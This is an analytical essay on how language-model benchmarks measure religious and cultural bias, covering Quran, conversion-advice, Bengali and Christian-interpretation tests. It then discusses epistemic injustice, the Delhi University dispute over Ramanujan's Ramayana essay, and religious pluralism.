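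Early Muslim scholars in different cities divided the same Quranic text into verses in different places, so their totals vary slightly. Abdelaal and colleagues use 6,236, the count from Kufa normally used with the Hafs recitation. More than half of their 2,013 Quran questions depend on verse numbers, because they ask how many verses a chapter has or which verse is at a given position.

One of these questions is how many verses chapter 18, al-Kahf, has. The options are 98, 111, 21 and 110, and the key gives 110. The program that generated the options took 111 from the previous chapter to use as a wrong answer. But 111 is also the traditional Basran count for al-Kahf, so a model that chose it would lose a mark for a number that Muslim scholars have long accepted. In the Medinan count, which Moroccan copies in the Warsh recitation follow, the chapter has 105 verses, so none of the options is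 correct.

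## Tests that compare religions and cultures

A test of Islamic law can check an answer against the ruling of a named school. Most broader tests compare whole religions or countries, such as Islam with Christianity or Egypt with Sweden, and can show that a model favours one over another. But a model can treat every religion evenly and still present the views of one school, caste or region as those of the whole religion.

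### Advice about changing religion

In May 2026, researchers from four religious universities (Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva) launched the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI). One of its first papers, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty et al., 2026), tested whether models treat a conversion between two groups the same way in both directions. A simulated user has belonged to one group all their life, feels drawn to another and asks for the model's thoughts. The 14 groups, which include atheists and agnostics, form 182 ordered pairs, so the 20 models gave 3,640 answers.

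GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). For each group, the researchers subtracted the average rating for leaving from the average rating for joining. A positive result means a model encourages people to join the group more than to leave it.

All 20 models favoured joining Catholicism and leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses. On average, models also favoured joining the Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and leaving atheism and agnosticism. The models differed on most other groups. The average for Buddhism was nearly neutral, but Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favoured joining it and Grok 4.20 strongly favoured leaving it. Random variation alone would produce some asymmetry, but the patterns persisted when the researchers repeated the test and reworded the question.

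The odds that a model would encourage someone to join were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher. If models encouraged half of people who wanted to become Catholic, they would encourage about a quarter of those who wanted to become Jehovah's Witnesses. The language was usually mild. GPT-5.4 told a Protestant drawn to the Witnesses to be very cautious and mentioned shunning and pressure to conform. That response scored 2. It also told a Protestant drawn to Orthodox Christianity to move slowly, but suggested services to attend and books to read. This response scored 5.

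To check the judge, GPT-5.4, six people rated 28 of the answers. The judge came within a point of their consensus in 88% of comparisons. However, the raters came from the research group, and the judge's instructions described the task as looking for bias. On Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, the judge differed from the human raters by an average of 0.8 points, a sizeable gap on a seven-point scale.

Israelsen and colleagues do not call the asymmetries bias, because some are justified. Jehovah's Witnesses shun many people who leave, so a warning about shunning is accurate. Rabbis have traditionally discouraged would-be converts, so a model that welcomed everyone equally would misdescribe Judaism. The right answer also depends on the branch, since Orthodox rabbis generally don't recognise Reform conversions. The study separates Sunni from Shia Muslims and Catholics from evangelical and mainline Protestants,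 but treats Jews, Hindus and Buddhists each as a single group.

### How often models mention religion

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), another CEFE-AI paper, measured how often models leave religion out of their answers. The researchers asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, marriage and honesty, without asking about religion directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models tested, judged whether each answer mentioned any religious idea, practice or leader. The researchers also asked 1,125 American adults whether they would expect such a mention. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* gives the results for three topics.

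| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The researchers' choice of questions makes the gap look larger than it would be for moral questions in general. They first used language models to select questions from real ChatGPT conversations, with instructions to keep only those where religion should be part of a strong answer. From a set of 343, they then kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and models' answers. Across all 343, the typical human rating was close to "maybe". The survey also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, who may expect different things from each other than from a chatbot.

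Some results are hard to accept as omissions of religion. When asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 gave only the scientific answer, 13.8 billion years, and was counted as silent on religion. When someone expressed regret over past mistakes, GPT-5.4 suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others. That answer still scored zero, although the judge's instructions give credit for a passing mention of a religious leader.

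The paper is also inconsistent about the topics on which models mention religion least. According to its abstract, models mention religion less for practical troubles such as grief than for abstract questions about meaning, but in its results by topic, grief scores among the highest and meaning and purpose among the lowest. The measure does not distinguish between religions, or between versions of the same religion, so a model that told every grieving user to see a pastor would score 100%.

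The sponsors have an interest in the results. Brigham Young University belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and one of the church's apostles gave the keynote address at the launch, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026). The B. H. Roberts Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes on Latter-day Saint history, helped pay for both papers and supplied a co-author. Of the 150 questions, 109 came from ChatGPT conversations, 26 from Latter-day Saint materials and 15 from Protestant, Catholic and Jewish contributors. No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation contributed any. But Wingate and colleagues disclose how they chose the questions, and they want models to bring up religion only where it is relevant.

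### Advice by a religion's own standards

A model can mention a user's religion and still give advice that the religion rejects. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tests the advice with 555 dilemmas from seven religious traditions and a secular one. For example, a user might ask how to skip Friday prayers for a regular work meeting. After the model answers, the user pushes back once. Two judge models then score the advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion in that tradition would say).

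When the prompt didn't mention the user's religion, the five models' advice to Catholics and Sunni Muslims scored −0.03 on average, compared with 0.45 for Buddhists, Taoists and secular users. One sentence stating that the user was a practising believer raised the Catholic and Sunni average to 0.40, and a one-page guide to the tradition raised it to 0.71. The scores with the religion stated are a fairer test, because a model can't be expected to apply Catholic rules to someone who may not be Catholic.

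Every model in the conversion study favoured Catholicism, but Catholics were among the users whose own standards the advice met least well. So whether a model favours a religion depends on the task. Kadous and colleagues think that models default to the habits of secular counselling, such as trying to relieve guilt and treating vows as renegotiable. In the test, Catholic and Islamic rules often conflict with those habits, while Buddhist and Taoist teachings rarely do.

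### Four religions in Bengali and English

The language of a question can change which religion a model assumes. *Is Lying Only Sinful in Islam?* (Hossain, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) presents BRAND, a dataset of 2,417 norms from Islam, Hinduism, Christianity and Buddhism, each in Bengali and English. In one task, models read a norm that belongs to a single religion and had to name the religion. The table shows the percentage of norms they identified correctly.

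| Model and language | Islam | Hinduism | Christianity | Buddhism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, Bengali | 98.7 | 72.9 | 58.6 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, English | 96.1 | 84.6 | 73.6 | 75.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B, Bengali | 92.1 | 81.1 | 69.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B, English | 92.6 | 80.6 | 80.3 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Bengali | 98.9 | 59.3 | 50.2 | 40.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, English | 85.0 | 71.0 | 94.2 | 63.6 |

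Llama seems to have defaulted to "Islam" for Bengali text, so the high scores for Islam in Bengali do not mean that the models represent Islam best. Llama answered "Islam" for most of the Hindu and Christian norms that it got wrong. Based on the numbers of norms and errors, at least 255 of its roughly 700 "Islam" answers in Bengali were wrong, so at most about 64% were right. "Islam" would be a reasonable guess about a writer in Bangladesh, where about nine in ten people are Muslim, but a poor one in the Indian state of West Bengal, where most Bengali speakers are Hindu.

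Some of the paper's other conclusions rest on very few answers. Hossain and colleagues also tested norms that several religions share, such as honesty, and looked at which religion a model chose when it wrongly assigned a norm to only one. When Gemini 2.0 Flash made this mistake in Bengali, it never chose Buddhism, which Hossain and colleagues interpret as learned exclusion of a minority religion. But Gemini answered correctly for 99.11% of the 777 norms, so it made only about seven mistakes and could easily have missed one of the four religions by chance.

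BRAND's answer key has another problem, which matters more for plural traditions. Two specialists in religion checked the whole dataset, but ChatGPT and DeepSeek wrote about 70% of the norms, so the key is likely to contain the versions that models already give by default. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that it records only mainstream interpretations. They give eating beef as an example of a Hindu taboo, though many Hindus in Kerala eat it, as do many Dalits, whom the caste system treats as outcastes. A model that explained this would score lower on the test than one that answered only "taboo".

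The five models are now well behind the best available. The scores are useful mainly as a warning that results in English may not hold in Bengali.

### Putting models on a map of national values

Researchers who study culture more broadly often use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since the 1980s. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers turn ten of the survey's measures, including the importance of God, trust in others and attitudes to abortion, into a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from valuing survival to valuing self-expression. Each country's position is the average of its respondents' positions.

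In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) put the survey questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and placed the answers on this map. The answers from all five were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking GPT-4 and later models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's position for 71% to 81% of the 107 countries and territories.

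That result is now out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested newer models from four companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 40 countries across several rounds of the survey. The models were good at placing countries where they stand on the map today, but unreliable about how those countries' values had changed.

A model can match a country's average position on the map and still miss divisions within the country. Suppose half of a country's people score −1 on the traditional-to-secular axis and the other half score +1. The average is 0, so a model whose answers always score 0 matches it without resembling anyone in the country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) handles such cases better because it compares models with the full distribution of a country's answers to 101 questions. But its only Indian sample is in Hindi,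 so it cannot show how well a model represents Tamil or Bengali speakers. Matching the national distribution also would not show that a model attributes views to the right communities.

Larger cultural groupings fit models' answers even less well. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested whether changes in the political slant of models' answers across 16 languages follow the "civilisations" of the political scientist Samuel Huntington, such as Western, Islamic and Hindu. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance, the median score across 330 reasonable ways of doing the analysis was 0.03.

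### Western names and foods

Cultural preferences can appear in word choice as well as in the stated opinions that surveys measure. CAMeL, a test that Tarek Naous and colleagues released in 2024, used 628 prompts from Arabic social media with a name, food or other item left blank. Models often favored a Western item even where the context was clearly Arab. GPT-4 and JAIS-Chat, a model built for Arabic, both filled such blanks with Western items in an example reproduced in VentureBeat's *Large language models exhibit significant Western cultural bias, study finds*.

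Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, extended the test to nine Asian languages. One Korean prompt reads "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try", followed by a blank. The researchers sampled 50 Asian and 50 Western items for each prompt and compared the probabilities that a model gave to every possible pair. The score is

Western preference = (pairs in which the Western item is more probable) ÷ (all pairs).

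With 2,500 pairs, a score of 35% means the model ranked the Western item above the local one 875 times. Since only local items suited these prompts, a good model should score between 0% and 5%. The four models mostly scored between 30% and 40%. Their scores were only slightly higher on prompts that suited any item, so the clues in the local prompts made little difference.

The way models divide words into tokens may explain part of this. Naous and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a name, so a name that a model splits into many tokens tends to get a lower probability. Models did better in languages whose scripts had more tokens of their own. More training text could explain this, as the researchers suggest, but so could shorter token sequences.

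Models favoured Western items in only some tasks. When they had to find a name or dish in a paragraph, they were usually more accurate with Asian items. Llama and Gemma were also more likely to misread a sentence as negative when it contained a Western item. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores may not apply to current chatbots.

Camellia treats India as one culture with four languages. The researchers collected most of the Indian items in Hindi, and annotators translated them into Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. A Punjabi dish can therefore count as a correct answer in a Malayalam post, even if a reader in Kerala would find it out of place. The Indian readers who checked model-written stories caught this kind of mistake because the stories were set in their own towns.

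### Tests within a religion or country

Researchers can find such mistakes only by testing smaller groups. Studies of Islam have compared legal schools and the Sunni and Shia branches. In Christianity, *THE FELLOWSHIP OF THY LLMs* (2026) tested six AI platforms on chapters 6 and 7 of Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, which discuss sex and marriage. In verse 6:9, for example, Paul uses two Greek words that many English Bibles translate as references to homosexual acts, but some scholars think they have a narrower meaning.

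By default, every platform interpreted all the ambiguous terms according to the same tradition. Every platform could make the strongest case for another reading when prompted. Of the commentaries they recommended, 63% were by conservative evangelicals and none were by social historians, who study the text in the context of Paul's society.

The design gives good evidence that the models could produce another reading but left it out unless asked. It is weak evidence of a general evangelical bias because it covers only one disputed passage. Evangelical publishers also produce many English commentaries, so the 63% should be compared with what a library or seminary reading list would recommend. The paper calls the alternative reading more rigorous, but a model asked for the strongest case for a poor reading will usually produce a persuasive one too.

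In a pilot study, *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias*, Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency when they tested four apps with broader questions on matters that divide churches. Rees Green, in *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society*, reports that the six questions included what the Bible says about equality between men and women, and that the researchers disguised their location to see whether the apps' theology changed with it. They found a "conservative evangelical bias". Four apps and six questions are too few to estimate the size of this bias, but the agreement with the Corinthians test makes it more plausible.

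The *AI Christian Benchmark*, from the evangelical organisation The Gospel Coalition, argues that chatbots should answer questions about each tradition from "the consensus of its adherents". This works well for the benchmark's own questions, such as whether Jesus rose from the dead, because nearly all churches give the same answer.

Kadous and colleagues measured how far such a consensus extends among Protestants. They first wrote one guide for six Protestant families, but models that followed it averaged 0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas and only 0.32 on Methodist ones. The score seemed to depend on which church the guide resembled. The researchers then had a language model answer each of 50 everyday pastoral questions seven times, once for each of the Lutheran, Reformed, Anglican, Baptist, Methodist, Pentecostal and Anabaptist traditions, using only that tradition's authoritative texts.

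The answers for all seven Protestant traditions contained the same practical advice on 78% of the questions and differed only in emphasis on another 6%. On the remaining 16%, they disagreed in substance, mainly about the use of force, oaths, money, household roles, and rules about the body and the calendar. The final test uses 36 of the questions with shared advice and none of the disputed ones. A good Protestant score therefore shows that a model gives sound advice where Protestants agree, but not that it can distinguish between traditions where they disagree, such as on whether a Christian may be a soldier. One family of models wrote and compared all the answers, so its default version of Protestantism may have made the traditions look more alike than they are.

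Some studies of South Asia have tested for differences between groups that an average for a whole country or language would hide. A 2025 study by Agrima Seth and colleagues examined caste and religion in model-written stories about life events in India and, according to *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), found that Hinduism was over-represented. Hossain and colleagues describe a study of Bengali by Wasi and colleagues, who tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot on everyday words that differ between Muslims and Hindus. For example, Bengali Muslims usually call water *pani*, and Bengali Hindus usually call it *jol*. When the prompt specified which usage to follow, the models were 75% to 85% accurate with the Muslim forms and 55% to 70% accurate with the Hindu ones.

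FaithfulBench has the same gap outside Protestantism, because it represents most religions through a single text. Its Buddhist dilemmas are based on the *Dhammapada*, a collection of early verses especially important in the Theravada Buddhism of Sri Lanka and Southeast Asia. Models that followed the Buddhist guide did very well, and the best two averaged a perfect 1.00. Repeating the seven-way Protestant comparison with several Buddhist traditions, including Zen and Tibetan Buddhism, would show how well these results hold beyond Theravada.

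## When giving one version is unfair, and when it is not

Sometimes one version of a tradition is what a person needs. A Catholic who asks how many books the Catholic Bible has should be told 73, without a survey of other churches' Bibles. When giving a single version causes harm, critics often call it "bias" or "erasure". These words cover at least four different wrongs, and fixing one may leave the others in place.

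### Four different wrongs

If a model writes that Rama kills Ravana in every version, it is wrong, because Lakshmana kills him in Vimalasuri's Jain version. The error misleads any reader, Jain or not, and accurate information corrects it.

Whether a model serves one group of users worse depends on how well it serves others. On FiqhQA, for example, GPT-4o's English answers were better on Hanafi law than on Maliki law. If its answers on Hanafi law were as bad as those on Maliki law, it would make more mistakes but would serve Hanafis and Malikis equally.

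An answer can also be accurate but disrespectful, for example if it summarises the Santal telling correctly and then calls it a corruption of the real story. Developers can also be disrespectful in how they use a community's texts. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, notes that language researchers often reuse translations of scripture that were originally made to attract new followers. He argues that researchers should consider this history as well as bias in the resulting models.

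Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to people as knowers, such as refusing to believe them because of who they are. The original definition is fairly narrow, and much of the writing on AI uses the term more loosely.

### Fricker's two forms

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "epistemic injustice" and distinguished two forms of it. One is testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against the speaker's social identity (Fricker, 2007, *Testimonial Injustice*). *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints about foul-smelling tap water until researchers found high levels of lead in it. A hearer who disbelieves someone because of an honest mistake rather than prejudice may do harm but does not commit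 testimonial injustice.

Hermeneutical injustice arises when a society lacks the concepts that some of its members need to understand or explain an important experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it had trouble saying what was wrong with it. No individual has to be prejudiced for this to happen, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes the prejudice as structural.

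In a later essay, *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker calls epistemic injustice "fundamentally a form of (direct or indirect) discrimination". Indirect discrimination matters for AI because a rule can disadvantage a group without mentioning it. For example, a quality filter may remove more of village elders' stories than of other people's, even if its developers have no opinion about the elders.

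### Applying the two forms to a model

A hearer commits testimonial injustice against a speaker, but a chatbot that answers a question is the speaker. Suppose a student tells a classmate that Sita was Ravana's daughter, which is how singers in her village tell the story. The classmate asks a chatbot, reads that King Janaka found Sita in a furrow, and concludes that the student's family has the story wrong.

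Kay and colleagues argue that this kind of injustice requires people to give the machine too much credibility, so that they believe it over the person it contradicts. But the classmate may trust the chatbot because it is usually right. In that case Fricker's definition would not apply, although the student has still lost credibility she deserved. The definition would apply if the classmate would have believed the same story from a student of a higher caste.

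A chatbot is in the hearer's position when the student types in the story herself and the chatbot replies that she is mistaken. Researchers could test for something like prejudice by sending a model the same account many times and changing only the user's stated caste, religion or region. If the model corrected all users equally often, the likely cause would be a lack of information about that version of the story. If it corrected Dalit users more often than others, the case would closely resemble the one Fricker describes, whether or not a model can hold a prejudice.

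Contributory injustice, a concept from the philosopher Kristie Dotson, fits most omitted versions better than hermeneutical injustice does, because the communities concerned understand their own stories well. *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) explains contributory injustice as the wilful use of unsuitable concepts when better ones are available. GPT-5-mini did something similar when its encyclopaedia article called Kampan a "redactor", as though he had edited Valmiki's text. A model cannot be wilful in the ordinary sense, but developers can be if they know about the problem and do nothing about it.

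A separate debate is whether people can wrong the model itself. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that people discount an AI's reports about its inner states merely because it is an AI, which resembles testimonial injustice. When a model recounts the Rama story, the greater danger is that people believe the model too readily.

### Recent work on generative AI

Kay and colleagues divide epistemic injustice in generative AI into four types. A model may repeat the prejudices in its training data to a very large audience, or a person may deliberately use it to discredit a group. A model may also lack the cultural knowledge to portray people properly, as when an image generator gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors the same broad American smile. Finally, it may give some groups poorer access to information. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths from an airstrike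 on alleged Kurdish militants when asked in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. Someone who asks in only one language has no reason to suspect there is another account.

Mollema adds the idea of "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which AI systems wear away a community's own concepts and ways of justifying beliefs. He calls this the automation of "epistemicide", the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos's word for the destruction of ways of knowing. His evidence includes research showing that GPT's answers resemble those of people in rich Western countries. This research supports a mismatch between models and many of their users, but it doesn't show that communities are losing their concepts over time. To test that, researchers would need to find out whether young people who rely on chatbots lose concepts that their elders still use.

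*Equity Bias* (2026) states that AI systems commit both of Fricker's forms of injustice. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) says models commit testimonial injustice when they mistranslate contributions in less dominant languages or rank them too low. These claims stretch the definition. A model that mistranslates Kiriol because it was trained on very little of it has not judged anyone's credibility. It gives Kiriol speakers worse service, which may well be unfair. Better data would largely fix that problem but would not cure a user's prejudice against Kiriol speakers.

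*Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (Milano and Prunkl, 2025) describes a process closer to Fricker's second form. When algorithms show each person different material, people cannot easily compare experiences, so they struggle to identify and name a harm they share. Chatbot conversations are also private, so a Maliki who receives a Hanafi ruling may take it for an isolated mistake, without knowing that many other Malikis have received the same ruling.

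### Indigenous and postcolonial scholars

Mollema warns that white male writers like him risk reducing other people's experiences to an abstract scheme. Scholars from communities whose knowledge outsiders have long collected often focus more on who controls that knowledge. In *Decolonizing Methodologies* (1999), the Māori scholar Linda Tuhiwai Smith objects that the West can "extract and claim ownership of our ways of knowing" while rejecting the people who developed them. On this view, developers could wrong Māori even if their model described every Māori tradition accurately, depending on how they got the material and whether Māori had agreed.

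The legal scholar Rebecca Tsosie, who is of Yaqui descent, applied Fricker's ideas to Indigenous peoples in a 2012 article. She argued that American policy on public health, the environment and the return of human remains relies on science that appears neutral but often works against Indigenous peoples. She wanted governments to treat them as equal participants in making policy, not as objects of discovery.

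Kay and colleagues also discuss Gayatri Spivak's 1988 argument that the "subaltern", people shut out of power, cannot speak because elites presume to speak for them. A chatbot that explains what the Santals believe raises the same problem, even if the explanation is correct. More complete answers would help reduce false statements and unequal service, but they would not resolve these objections.

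### The argument in four premises

The main argument that a one-version answer is unfair runs as follows:

1. The tradition accepts several versions.
2. The model presents one of them as the tradition's own.
3. Users rely on the answer.
4. The people whose version is left out bear the cost.

The conclusion is that the answer treats those people unfairly.

Not every tradition accepts several versions. The Sunni schools of law recognise one another, but churches do not accept one another's lists of biblical books, and the makers of some Rama tellings rejected other versions. In an essay that the magazine Open reprinted as *The essay Delhi University deemed unfit for its students*, Ramanujan quotes a Jain sage on the Hindu account of Ravana: "Wrong-thinking poetasters and fools tell these lies." In such cases the premise should say that members dispute which version is right. The argument still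 works, because a model that presents one side's version as the whole tradition has taken that side.

Many answers that give only one version don't imply that it is the only one. "In Valmiki's poem, Gautama makes Ahalya invisible" implies nothing about other tellings. If a user has said that he is a Hanafi, "You don't need to wash again after touching your wife" is a complete answer. But "Islam requires you to wash again" does imply that there is only one version, because it presents one school's rule as the rule for all Muslims.

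The evidence that users rely on these answers is mostly indirect. ChatGPT receives many requests about religion, but this doesn't show that users believe the answers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that fluent, finished answers shift the work of checking to the user and make it easier to skip. Mollema considers the objection that users need not take a model's answers at face value. He replies that people need grounds for doubt, and that those who have seen a chatbot answer easy questions correctly often have none. A model may offer another view only when a user presses for it, and to do that the user must already know that another view exists.

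Links to sources help only partly. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) argues that users must be able to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an answer, and that citations alone do not guarantee this. A link to a translation of Valmiki lets someone check what Valmiki wrote, but it does not show that Vimalasuri wrote a different version. Researchers could directly measure how much people rely on a chatbot's account by showing it beside a conflicting one from a member of the community and asking which they believe.

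Leaving out one version of a tradition can also harm people who don't hold that version. If a Maliki user follows a Hanafi ruling by mistake, the harm falls on that user. If schoolchildren learn only one Rama story, they all lose something, and children from families with another telling may also find that nobody believes them. Some may stop telling it, which Dotson calls testimonial smothering. A single answer does very little of this harm, so the claim that giving one version is unfair depends on the same omission recurring across many conversations.

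An omission can also be harmless or even welcome. A chatbot that says Lakshmana drew a line around the hut leaves out Valmiki's version, but people will still take Valmiki's admirers seriously as sources of knowledge. Aboriginal communities that restrict a ceremonial story would usually prefer a model to omit it.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because people sometimes bear a burden for a good reason. The argument also needs the premise that nothing justifies the burden in this case. Most objections to the argument are attempts to justify the burden.

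### The dispute at Delhi University

Some members of a tradition hold that it has one authoritative source and are insulted when others are listed beside it. The dispute over Ramanujan's essay, in which he argues that Valmiki's Ramayana is one telling among many, shows how strong this feeling can be. According to Frontline, an Indian news magazine, activists from the ABVP, a Hindu nationalist student organisation, vandalised the office of the head of Delhi University's history department in 2008. In a memorandum, they called the essay malicious and offensive to the beliefs of millions of Hindus. Among other things, they objected to its report that some Southeast Asian tellings portray the monkey god Hanuman as a ladies' man, when Hindus generally revere him as celibate.

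The history department kept the essay. Opponents went to the Delhi High Court, which declined to judge an academic matter. They then went to the Supreme Court, which told the university to consult experts. Three of the four historians the university chose found nothing objectionable. The fourth thought the essay scholarly but feared its effect on "impressionable minds", and doubted that college teachers, especially non-Hindus, could handle it.

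On 9 October 2011, the university's Academic Council voted to drop the essay. Hinduism Today (2011) reports that nine of the 120 members present dissented, while Jaganathan (2011), in *Let a Thousand Ramayanas Bloom*, reports ten of about sixty. One of the two replacement essays was by Romila Thapar, who also holds that the story has many tellings, so the council did not remove the idea from the course altogether. Some members had argued that dropping the essay did no harm because Oxford University Press no longer published it, but the press later decided to reprint it, according to Deccan Herald (2012).

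The fourth expert's point about teachers would be reasonable without the remark about their religion. A teacher can say that an Untouchable bard sang of Ravana sneezing Sita out, and explain what the song means to the people who perform it. A chatbot that gives only the sneeze may seem to mock the story. This is a reason to add context rather than omit the telling.

Jaganathan, who had taught the essay for five years, replied that Ramanujan recorded these traditions without endorsing them. Her students asked whether losing the Jain and Buddhist tellings would also hurt Jains and Buddhists: "Do they count for less than Hindus?" Leaving a version out can offend people too, so offence alone cannot determine which versions to include.

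### The case for Valmiki

Frontline's report is openly hostile to the essay's opponents, so it is a poor guide to their best arguments. Two of the passages they disliked, Indra's thousand vaginas and Ravana's pregnancy, are not in Valmiki, although the report claims that most of the passages are.

The Dharma Dispatch's *Busting the Spurious Narrative of 300 Ramayanas* takes the opposing view and calls Ramanujan's essay a "deliberate fabrication" meant to displace Valmiki as the original author. It argues that Valmiki composed for aesthetic delight and universal human values, while later Jain, Buddhist and Hindu sectarian poets used his story to spread their own doctrines. It also cites the ninth-century critic Anandavardhana, who warned poets not to alter the Ramayana as they pleased, and adds that traditional writers held Valmiki in high esteem even when they departed from him.

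These are good reasons to regard Valmiki's poem as the most honoured telling, and Anandavardhana's warning shows that the wish to protect it is much older than modern politics. But the warning also suggests that poets were already changing the story. The Dharma Dispatch lists many such changes, noting for example that the Sanskrit poet Kalidasa had Ahalya turn to stone centuries before Kampan did. It disputes only that other tellings have equal authority, not that they exist and have followers.

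Sahapedia's *A Tale of Three Couples and their Poet* calls Valmiki's Ramayana the central text because it is the oldest full literary telling and most others draw on it or respond to it, but does not treat it as more authentic. In the poem's opening, Valmiki hears the story from the sage Narada, so even his own version does not present him as its inventor.

Calling the Rama tradition "plural" can therefore mean that people have told the story in many ways, which is a historical fact both sides accept, or that every telling is equally valid, which is a position in the dispute. One of the Delhi experts took that position when he wrote, as The Hindu quotes him, that "No sanctity or special privilege can be attached to any version." A model can state the historical fact without attribution, but it should attribute the position to those who hold it, such as Richman. It should also attribute the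 claim that Valmiki's is the one true *Ramayana*.

Some devotees will object to an answer that describes the Jain telling as a *Ramayana* at all. But an answer that called it a distortion would side with those devotees and tell the reader less about what Jains and Hindus believe.

### Unequal versions and short answers

Versions differ in how well scholars can document them, how many people follow them and how much respect they command, and a version can rank high on one measure and low on another. Sahapedia notes that Valmiki's version has fewer followers than Tulsidas's or the television serial. A model can fairly give the little-recorded Kannada song cycle less space than Tulsidas's poem, because equal space would wrongly suggest that the two are equally well known.

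A short answer must also leave out nearly everything, so omission alone cannot be a wrong. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, offer a definition that takes this into account. To show erasure, a critic has to specify six things, which the Rama story can illustrate:

| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Target: who or what may be erased | Vimalasuri's telling |
| Object of analysis: where to look | A chatbot's answer about how Ravana dies |
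| Base knowledge: what the answer should reflect | The Rama tradition as a whole |
| Background conditions: the pattern not to repeat | The habit of treating Jain tellings as mere distortions |
| Alternative: a better answer | One that leaves room for other tellings |
| De-emphasis: how the actual answer falls short | It implies that there is only one ending |

If the user asks how Ravana dies in Valmiki's poem, the base knowledge is that poem alone, and leaving out Vimalasuri's version erases nothing. If the user asks about the Rama story in general, the critic must still describe a better answer that fits in the same space, which is often possible. For example, "In the Ramayana, Rama kills Ravana" and "In most tellings, Rama kills Ravana" are both six words long, but only the first implies that there is nothing more to know.

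The hardest component to agree on is what the model should say instead. Liu and colleagues found that earlier studies rarely specified this. They credit Mollema with facing the problem by asking how a model should answer "What gives life to the body?" if it should not default to a Western view. Listing one biological process and several religious ideas would present different kinds of answer as if they were rivals, though it might seem fair.

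### Reporting, judging and religious pluralism

Many believers worry that an answer listing several views implies that none of them is really true. Separating three kinds of statement helps to assess this worry. "Muslims believe that the Quran is the word of God" reports a belief. "The Quran is the word of God" presents that belief as true. "Islam and Christianity are equally good paths to the same ultimate reality" states a philosophical thesis called religious pluralism, whose best-known defender was John Hick.

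The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Diversity (Pluralism)* contrasts pluralism with exclusivism and inclusivism. Exclusivists hold that their own view on a disputed religious question is true, or at least closer to the truth than any rival. Inclusivists hold that their religion has the fullest truth but that others contain part of it. Pluralists, exclusivists and inclusivists can all agree that Catholics count 73 books in the Bible and most Protestants count 66.

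Pluralism is itself one side in a dispute. Hick thought that the great religions all help people turn from self-centredness towards an ultimate reality. The theologian Mark Heim, also a pluralist, objected that this still recognises only one kind of salvation, and argued that religions offer different ones. A chatbot that tells users that all religions lead to the same place therefore contradicts Heim as well as most conservative Christians and Muslims.

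Public schools face a similar problem. The encyclopedia describes a widely used guideline that schools should make students aware of religions without asking them to accept any of them. Teaching that all religions are equally valid would violate it, because some students would have to give up central doctrines. The guideline would also suit a general-purpose chatbot, but not one that a church or mosque has built to teach its own faith.

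Islamic law shows that people can accept several versions without being relativists. Many jurists who recognise all four Sunni schools have held that God has one correct ruling on each question, but that nobody can always be certain which it is. According to a well-known hadith, a judge who reaches the right decision earns two rewards, and one who tries sincerely but errs earns one. A model can list the schools' rulings without implying that all of them are right, and many of the jurists it describes would deny that they are.

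Accurate reporting can still mislead through its wording. Putting "Catholics believe" next to "scholars know" makes the Catholic view sound weaker. A model should use "believe" for every tradition's doctrines or for none.

### Medicine and other claims that evidence can test

Traditional medicine makes many claims that doctors can test, unlike the claim that Rama was a god. A question about a herb may therefore need two answers. The first is what the tradition prescribes, where practitioners and texts are the authorities and the earlier points about versions apply. The second is whether the remedy works and is safe, which depends on evidence from trials and patients, whoever makes the claim.

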